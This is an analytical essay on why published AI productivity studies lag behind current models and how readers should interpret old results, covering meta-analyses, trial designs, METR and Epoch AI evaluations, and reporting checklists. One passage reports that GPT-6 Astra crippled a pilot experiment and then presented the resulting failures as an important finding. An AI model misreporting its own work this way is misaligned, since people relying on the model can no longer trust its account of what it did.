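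Maier and colleagues found the same pattern across studies, with an average g of 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The setting accounted for about 36% of the variation between studies. Laboratory tasks are short and self-contained, while work on real software involves old code, colleagues and quality checks. However, only three of the studies took place in companies, and the reported p-value of 0.448 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.7 for their average.

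The units also explain part of the difference. Ordinary work varies more from week to week than a set task does, so the same percentage gain produces a smaller g. For the control group in Microsoft's Copilot trial (0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49), a 26% increase would be a g of only 0.15 (0.26 × 0.86 / 1.49). A company that reads 0.19 as negligible could therefore overlook a useful effect.

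Inexperienced participants could also inflate results. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of people using generative AI for work tasks. Of the 26 that reported who gained most, 16 found that less skilled or less experienced people did. If AI raises a novice's output by 30% and an expert's by 5%, a trial with 80% novices would find an average gain of 25%, but a workforce with 40% novices would gain 15%. It is unclear how often inexperience inflates results. Maier and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference between students and experienced programmers, and in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people hired through online task platforms gained less than other participants.

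Selective publication is the hardest of these errors to measure, because nobody can count the results that researchers never released. Small studies offer a clue. A small experiment produces a noisy estimate, and if researchers publish mainly the impressive ones, small studies will report larger effects on average than big ones. Coupé and Wu tested for this with the regression

estimated gain = β₀ + β₁ × (standard error) + error

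where β₀ is the gain one would expect from a perfectly precise study. They estimate β₀ at 7.4% and β₁ at 1.51, so a study with a standard error of 10 points would report a gain of about 22% on average. Without the correction, the average gain is 16.7%.

Coupé and Wu also ran a version that uses the square of the standard error, which brings the estimate back to 16.7%. They prefer that figure, following the usual practice of switching to the squared version once the simpler test finds a real effect. But the simpler version fits better by the measure they use to choose between their other models. The small studies may also differ in ways unrelated to publication, such as using tasks that suit AI. Vaccaro and colleagues and Maier and colleagues also found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, but a standard method for filling in missing studies added none in either case. The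 true average could plausibly lie anywhere between 7% and 17%.

Most readers see a higher figure than either of these. Twenty of the 45 studies gave a percentage gain in the abstract, and those gains averaged about 33%. Someone who read only the abstracts would see roughly twice the gain that Coupé and Wu estimate from the full set of results, or more than four times the lowest estimate.

The largest error comes from treating a gain on one task as a gain for a whole job or economy. Coupé and Wu warn that a 17% gain on a task doesn't mean that employers need 17% fewer people, since jobs consist of many tasks and AI doesn't help with all of them. According to Karger and colleagues, workers used generative AI in an estimated 3.35% of work hours in 2024, and the median economist in their survey expected 10.1% in 2030. A 17% rise in output per hour cuts the time needed for the same output by 14.5%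 (1 − 1/1.17). If that saving applied to a tenth of all work hours, it would amount to about 1.5% of the total. Similarly, workers in surveys report saving a few per cent of their working hours, according to *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), a review by the ILO, the United Nations' labour agency.

In many productivity studies, other errors therefore offset at least some of the lag's effect. The errors in both directions are large, and which is larger depends on what the reader wants to know.

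### What the best models can do now

Someone who uses a published study to judge the best current models will almost certainly be too pessimistic, unless they know how much models have improved since then. Few of the errors that would make them too optimistic apply here, because an evaluation study grades the model's own work. Its results don't depend on whether participants were novices or whether a company had time to review the output.

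The typical evaluation study is roughly 10 to 15 ECI points behind the frontier when it appears, or about nine to thirteen months of recent progress. If 5 points still correspond to about one doubling of METR's time horizon, a reader would underestimate the length of the software tasks that models can handle by a factor of four to eight. For a typical medical randomised trial, which is 21 months behind, the factor would be about 30. These factors depend on a rough conversion and apply to only one kind of work, so the direction of the error is much more certain than its size.

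A study can still overrate current models if it relies on tidy questions, because high scores on those may exaggerate how well AI handles open-ended work. Epoch AI's test of six models on its own work suggests as much. This problem comes from what a test measures, so testing an older model wouldn't fix it.

### What AI is doing to work now

For the present effect on a task, the direction of the error can change as a study ages. The overstatement in an abstract stays the same after publication, while the models keep improving. The table starts from Coupé and Wu's two averages and applies Merali's figure of 8% less time per year, using

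gain with a current model = (1 + gain with the old model) / 0.92^years − 1

| Age of the tested model when someone reads the study | If the old model raised output by 17% | If the old model raised output by 7.4% |
|---|---|---|
| New | 17% | 7% |
| 1.3 years | 30% | 20% |
| 3 years | 50% | 38% |

A reader who remembers the 33% from the abstracts would be 3 to 13 points too optimistic about a model 1.3 years old, the median age at publication in Gabashvili's collection of evaluation studies. If the model is three years old, the same reader would be 5 to 17 points too pessimistic. The two errors cancel when the model is between about 1.5 and 2.6 years old.

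This calculation treats gains in quality as gains in speed, and the 8% is very uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 15%, so the true gain after three years could be anywhere from 9% to 91%. Many people also use older or cheaper models than the best available, which lowers the present effect and makes an old study less misleading. For a typical study read within about a year of publication, nobody can say with confidence whether the age of its model makes readers too pessimistic overall.

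The direction of the error is clearer for some individual studies. Anyone who cites METR's early-2025 slowdown as the effect of coding tools today is probably too pessimistic, since METR's later data suggest that AI saved time. Anyone who assumes that a whole company will gain as much as people did in a laboratory study is probably too optimistic, even if the study used an old model. A 50% productivity gain on the tasks where people use AI saves a third of the time spent on them. If those tasks made up a tenth of working hours, the total saving would be about 3%, far below the 17% that the older models achieved on single tasks.

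### What AI will do in five or ten years

Relying on old studies probably makes long-range forecasts too low, because a forecaster who assumes the measured saving will stay the same leaves out the progress since the test and any progress to come. But the direct effect is small. Updating the saving in Acemoglu's formula to the end of 2025 adds only about 0.04 percentage points a year to his forecast of productivity growth.

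The effect would be larger if old results also made forecasters doubt that AI will become highly capable. The survey by Karger and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much that could matter. The economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%. Their median forecast for annual TFP growth in 2030 was 1.2%, rising to 2.0% if they assumed that scenario. If one treats these medians as averages, growth without rapid progress would have to be about 1.07% for the numbers to fit:

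0.14 × 2.0 + 0.86 × 1.07 ≈ 1.2

If better-informed economists put the probability of rapid progress at 50%, their 2030 forecast would rise by 0.3 points, to about 1.5%. The 2050 forecast, which was 1.5% overall and 2.5% under rapid progress, would rise by about 0.4 points. Even certainty of rapid progress would add only 0.8 points in 2030 and 1 point in 2050.

An error of 0.04 to 0.4 percentage points a year is therefore plausible. Over ten years, that would change the level of productivity by between 0.4% and about 4%. The upper figure applies only if old studies are the whole reason for the low probability, which is unlikely because economists can also see new models being released. It also depends on the economists' own view of how very capable AI would affect growth. If that view is badly wrong, their forecasts could be far too low, but trials of newer models might do little to correct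 it.

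## Can studies keep up, and how should an old one be read?

About two thirds of a model's age in a published evaluation study builds up before submission, so faster journals could reduce only the remaining third. Researchers who want current results have to change the study itself. Several designs shorten the lag, but each lacks some of what makes a slow trial convincing.

### Letting the model vary

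The simplest way to keep a trial current is to let participants use any tool they like, as METR did with its programmers. Nobody has to choose a model months ahead, and the results apply to tools that people choose themselves. But the treatment then has no clear definition. If programmers get faster between spring and autumn, the cause may be a better model, a better code editor or more practice, and the researchers can't tell which.

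Merali instead tested 13 models at once and estimated a trend, which others can extend to later models. But this leaves few participants per model. Dividing 500 people evenly between 13 models and a group without AI puts about 36 in each group. Comparing two of these groups gives a standard error 2.6 times as large (√(250/36)) as splitting all 500 people in half. The experiment therefore estimates each model's effect imprecisely, and the trend is only useful if effects keep changing smoothly, which they might not when a new kind of tool appears, such as the coding agent.

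Bin Tareaf and colleagues propose that medical researchers either name the newest model when they register a trial's protocol and adapt from there, or treat the model as a replaceable part. A hospital could, for example, test a procedure in which a doctor corrects discharge letters drafted by a model, without tying the trial to a particular model. But registration exists partly to stop researchers from changing a trial once they have seen some results, and a team that can upgrade whenever it likes may do so when the results look disappointing. The protocol would therefore need a fixed rule for upgrades, such as moving to the supplier's newest model on the first day of each quarter.

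### When the model changes during a trial

The model probably changed midway through some trials, though this was unplanned. GitHub Copilot was changing during the trials that Cui and colleagues pooled. METR's second trial with programmers covered late 2025, and participants who were still working when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November could switch to it. Neither study produced a separate estimate for each model. It is hard to find trials in which researchers planned a change of model and reported the effects of both the old and the new one.

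Such a trial averages the effects of two models, and separating them takes a very large sample. Suppose an insurer tests an assistant on 200 claims handlers in spring, then tests it with a newer model on another 200 in autumn. Each season, half of the handlers get the assistant. If handlers' output has a standard deviation of 2 claims an hour, each season's estimate has a standard error of √(2²/100 + 2²/100) = 0.28, and the difference between the seasons has a standard error of √(0.28² + 0.28²) = 0.40. If the old model adds 1 claim an hour and the new one adds 1.4, the improvement of 0.4 is no larger than its standard error. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the insurer would need about 3,100 handlers instead of 400.

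Even then, something other than the new model might explain the improvement. The autumn control group corrects for anything that changes everyone's speed, such as simpler claims, but not for anything that changes how much the assistant helps, such as better training. A study can avoid this problem by keeping the old model running after the new one arrives and randomly assigning people to the old model, the new model or no AI. That requires a supplier that hasn't retired the old model and an employer willing to leave some staff with a worse tool. METR compared Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 in this way on a fixed research task, though without a group that had no AI.

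### METR's six alternatives

METR's second trial probably underestimated the benefit of AI because programmers avoided working without it. In February 2026, METR listed six other ways to measure productivity. The table gives each method's main weakness and what METR has found with it. A dash means METR does not appear to have published a result.

| Design | Main weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | Expensive, with little time to learn a tool | – |
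| Usage records | No comparison group | Tasks done 1.5 to 13 times as fast, for seven staff |
| Questionnaires | People misjudge their own gains | Median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in value, 3 times in speed |
| Fixed tasks, with or without AI | Tasks may not resemble ordinary work | Fable 5 users matched eight hours' work with Opus 4.6 in about 4.4 |
| Tests of agents working alone | No people involved | A preview of Mythos could do software tasks of about 3 hours with 80% reliability |
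| Assigning each person to AI or no AI for all tasks | Fewer willing participants, less precision | – |

Higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI, but the cost rises as AI improves. At METR's rate of $50 an hour, a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without costs $100 to observe in the group using AI and $1,000 in the group working without it.

Assigning people instead of tasks would stop participants from holding back particular tasks, since they would know in advance whether they could use AI. But each task would provide less information. The second trial had 57 programmers and about 800 tasks, or 14 each. If differences between programmers account for a fifth of the variation in task time, 800 tasks assigned by person would provide about as much information as 220 independent ones (800 / (1 + 13 × 0.2)). People who dislike working without AI would also be even less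 likely to join.

Usage records are much faster to collect. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of its staff's Claude Code sessions from January 2026 and published the results on 17 February. A language model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts without AI. To measure the time staff actually spent, METR counted the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The estimated time without AI was about 1.5 to 13 times the time spent, depending on the person.

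These figures are best read as a rough upper limit. METR checked the language model's estimates against only 34 human ones, and they were typically off by a factor of two or three, usually too high. The transcripts also leave out everything people did without AI. Someone who codes with AI at four times the normal speed for four hours, then spends four hours in meetings, gets 20 hours' worth of work done in 8, an overall gain of 2.5 times. People also use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For one staff member, such jobs made up about 47% of the estimated time in the pull requests that METR checked.

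In the transcripts, the person with the largest savings had an average of at least 2.3 main agents running at once. METR's trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they may have missed gains from working on several together.

METR also ran its questionnaire quickly, collecting answers from February to April 2026 and publishing the results on 11 May. As a rough check on the large gains people claimed, METR (2026) asked how much pay they would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary, but some people offered more than their entire pay, and a language model had estimated the salaries. METR would like to survey the same people again, which would show whether the gain they forecast for March 2027 matches the gain they report then, but not whether either number is accurate.

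Others can also learn more from old trials when researchers release their data. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% across the second trial but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Since participants admitted withholding such tasks from the trial, the difference supports METR's view that the trial's average speedup was too low.

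Company records allow much larger studies with a short lag. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, a study of Microsoft's early-2026 rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, was public by July. Such studies can follow thousands of people doing ordinary work, but unless the company chooses at random who gets the tool first, early users may differ from everyone else.

### Rerunning the same tasks

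Researchers can give every new model the same fixed set of tasks, so they need to recruit only graders. The Remote Labor Index does this with freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept each result, comparing it with a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

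The sixfold rise reflects a better set-up as well as better models. According to The Decoder, the agents could operate graphical programs directly, had up to 24 hours of computing time per project, and worked with a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Separating the two effects would require running the original agent in the new set-up. Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 better isolates the effect of the model, because both had the improved set-up. The newer model succeeded about twice as often.

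Rerunning tasks measures what a model can do alone, so it can't replace a productivity experiment, but it can indicate when one is out of date. If a new model completes tasks that its predecessor failed, a trial in which people did those tasks with the older model probably needs repeating.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tests very recent models on real tasks from its own work. Hong published the latest results on 17 November 2026, eight days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, one of the six models tested. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

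Epoch grades the work against the requirements an employee would have to meet, and a model must meet all of them to pass. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leaders in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two newer models were roughly tied on the ECI, so the index did not reflect the large difference in how well they did Epoch's work.

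A model that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to replacing an employee, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, it limited their output so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A person would still have to notice the mistake and redo the work. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to use. Both models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

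The result that no model passed any task should be read with care, partly because of how the tasks were chosen. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops the tasks AI has mastered will tend to show few passes, however good the models become. The sample is also small, with 11 tasks in the October round and one attempt at each. A model that could pass 24% of similar tasks would still have a 5% chance of failing all 11 (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

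Newer evidence is therefore not always more favourable to AI. Epoch's result may look poor beside Noy and Zhang's experiment, where ChatGPT cut writing time by 40%, even though Epoch tested models more than three years newer. The two aren't directly comparable, because Noy and Zhang measured people working with AI and Epoch measured AI working alone. Recent records of software work are also mixed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, describes data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 programmers up to May 2026. Individual gains persisted, but review times, bugs per programmer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the gains. Chen and Stratton, by contrast, found no rise in bug reports, so newer data haven't settled whether quality has suffered.

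### What authors should report

Researchers who can't test a newer model can at least state clearly which one they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting checklist based on the settings that affect what a model can do. In their audit, only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models and 2.2% of abstracts stated whether reasoning was switched on. Medicine already has checklists for clinical trials, prediction models and diagnostic tests that involve AI, but none covers the most common kind of study, in which researchers try a named model on an applied task. VERSIO-AI is meant to fill that gap as a short supplement to the others.

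The version of the checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor published was still open to comment. The checklist can't show whether an unreported setting would have changed a result, and its effect would depend on enforcement. Under CONSORT-AI, the existing guideline for trials of AI, researchers should already report the version of the algorithm, yet half of the randomised trials that Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined didn't give it in the title or abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to require disclosure, and they want funders to make grants conditional on it and to pay for access to models. Paying for access would help researchers who test old models because of their low price.

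Even a careful author may not know exactly which version of a model was tested, because a company can change the model behind a product name without telling users. Only seven of the 40 papers in Iacono's audit named the model precisely enough to identify the version. When a paper doesn't, the test date is the most useful detail, because readers can use it to narrow down the possibilities.

### Claims that age quickly and slowly

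Iacono suggests asking how fast each claim in a paper goes out of date, instead of assigning one age to the whole paper.

| Kind of claim | Examples | How quickly it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability | Accuracy, rankings, "AI cannot do this" | Quickly, after a major new model |
| Behaviour of a product | Refusals, speed, cost | Quickly, when the product changes |
| Patterns of error | Types of failure, effects of prompts | Varies, since a pattern can outlast a score |
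| Effects on people and organisations | Trust, learning, adoption, workflow | Often slowly |

One author proposed these categories, and nobody has tested whether they predict which results will last. Findings about who benefits probably belong in the slowest group, but they still depend on the model. In Merali's experiment, slower translators benefited more from AI than faster ones, and larger models widened that gap. Workflow can also change abruptly. When coding agents arrived, much of the delay in software teams moved from writing code to reviewing it.

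For claims that age quickly, Iacono recommends adding a dated note when a journal accepts the paper, listing new models and the conclusions they might affect. If a claim is important, the authors should also rerun a small set of cases, chosen in advance, on a newer model. The set might include hard questions, borderline ones and serious failures.

Retesting only the questions an old model got wrong would be misleading, because language models often give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly and gets 60 wrong. If researchers ask it those 60 again, it will get about 42 right, and they might mistake this for progress. They should therefore include questions the old model answered correctly and, if that model is still available, rerun it too.

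Iacono also recommends wording that ties a result to its model and date. METR's summary of its first trial with programmers provides a good test. METR wrote that AI tools "caused a 20% slowdown in completing tasks among experienced open-source developers", and added that the data came from February to June 2025. That is already better than "AI slows programmers down", but it leaves out the model and rounds up the estimate. A fuller version would be:

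Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%) to complete tasks on their own projects when they could use AI tools. They mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The 19% slowdown is a finding that dates quickly, and METR's later trial has already cast doubt on whether it applies to newer tools. The programmers' mistaken belief that AI had saved them time may be a more lasting finding because it concerns people's judgement, though the error could shrink if better tools really do save time.

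### How to read an old study

A reader can deal with most old studies in four steps.

1. Find the model and the date of the test. The methods section is the best place to look, because abstracts often omit both. If the paper says only "ChatGPT", use the test date to work out which models it could mean, and treat the answer as uncertain. The publication date is a poor substitute, since the customer-support study appeared in a journal in 2025 but tested a model from 2020.

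2. Decide which question the study is supposed to answer. A trial of GPT-4o is a poor guide to the best AI of December 2026. It may still describe an office that uses a similar model, and it may show who tends to benefit. A forecast of economic growth also needs to know how many tasks AI can do and how widely firms will use it, which a single trial can't provide.

3. Look for a repeat with a newer model, preferably on similar work and with a similar comparison group. For programmers, METR's late-2025 results are better evidence about newer tools than any adjustment to its early-2025 figure, despite their bias. If the repeat also used different tasks or a better set-up, don't credit the whole change to the model.

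4. Adjust the number only if someone has measured a trend for that kind of work. For short professional tasks done through a chat window, Merali's estimate of 8% less time per year is a reasonable starting point, with its range of 0.5% to 15%. It doesn't apply to accuracy scores, to programmers using agents or to a whole company's output. Where no trend exists, keep the original number, attach the model and date to it, and say at most which way a newer model would probably move it.
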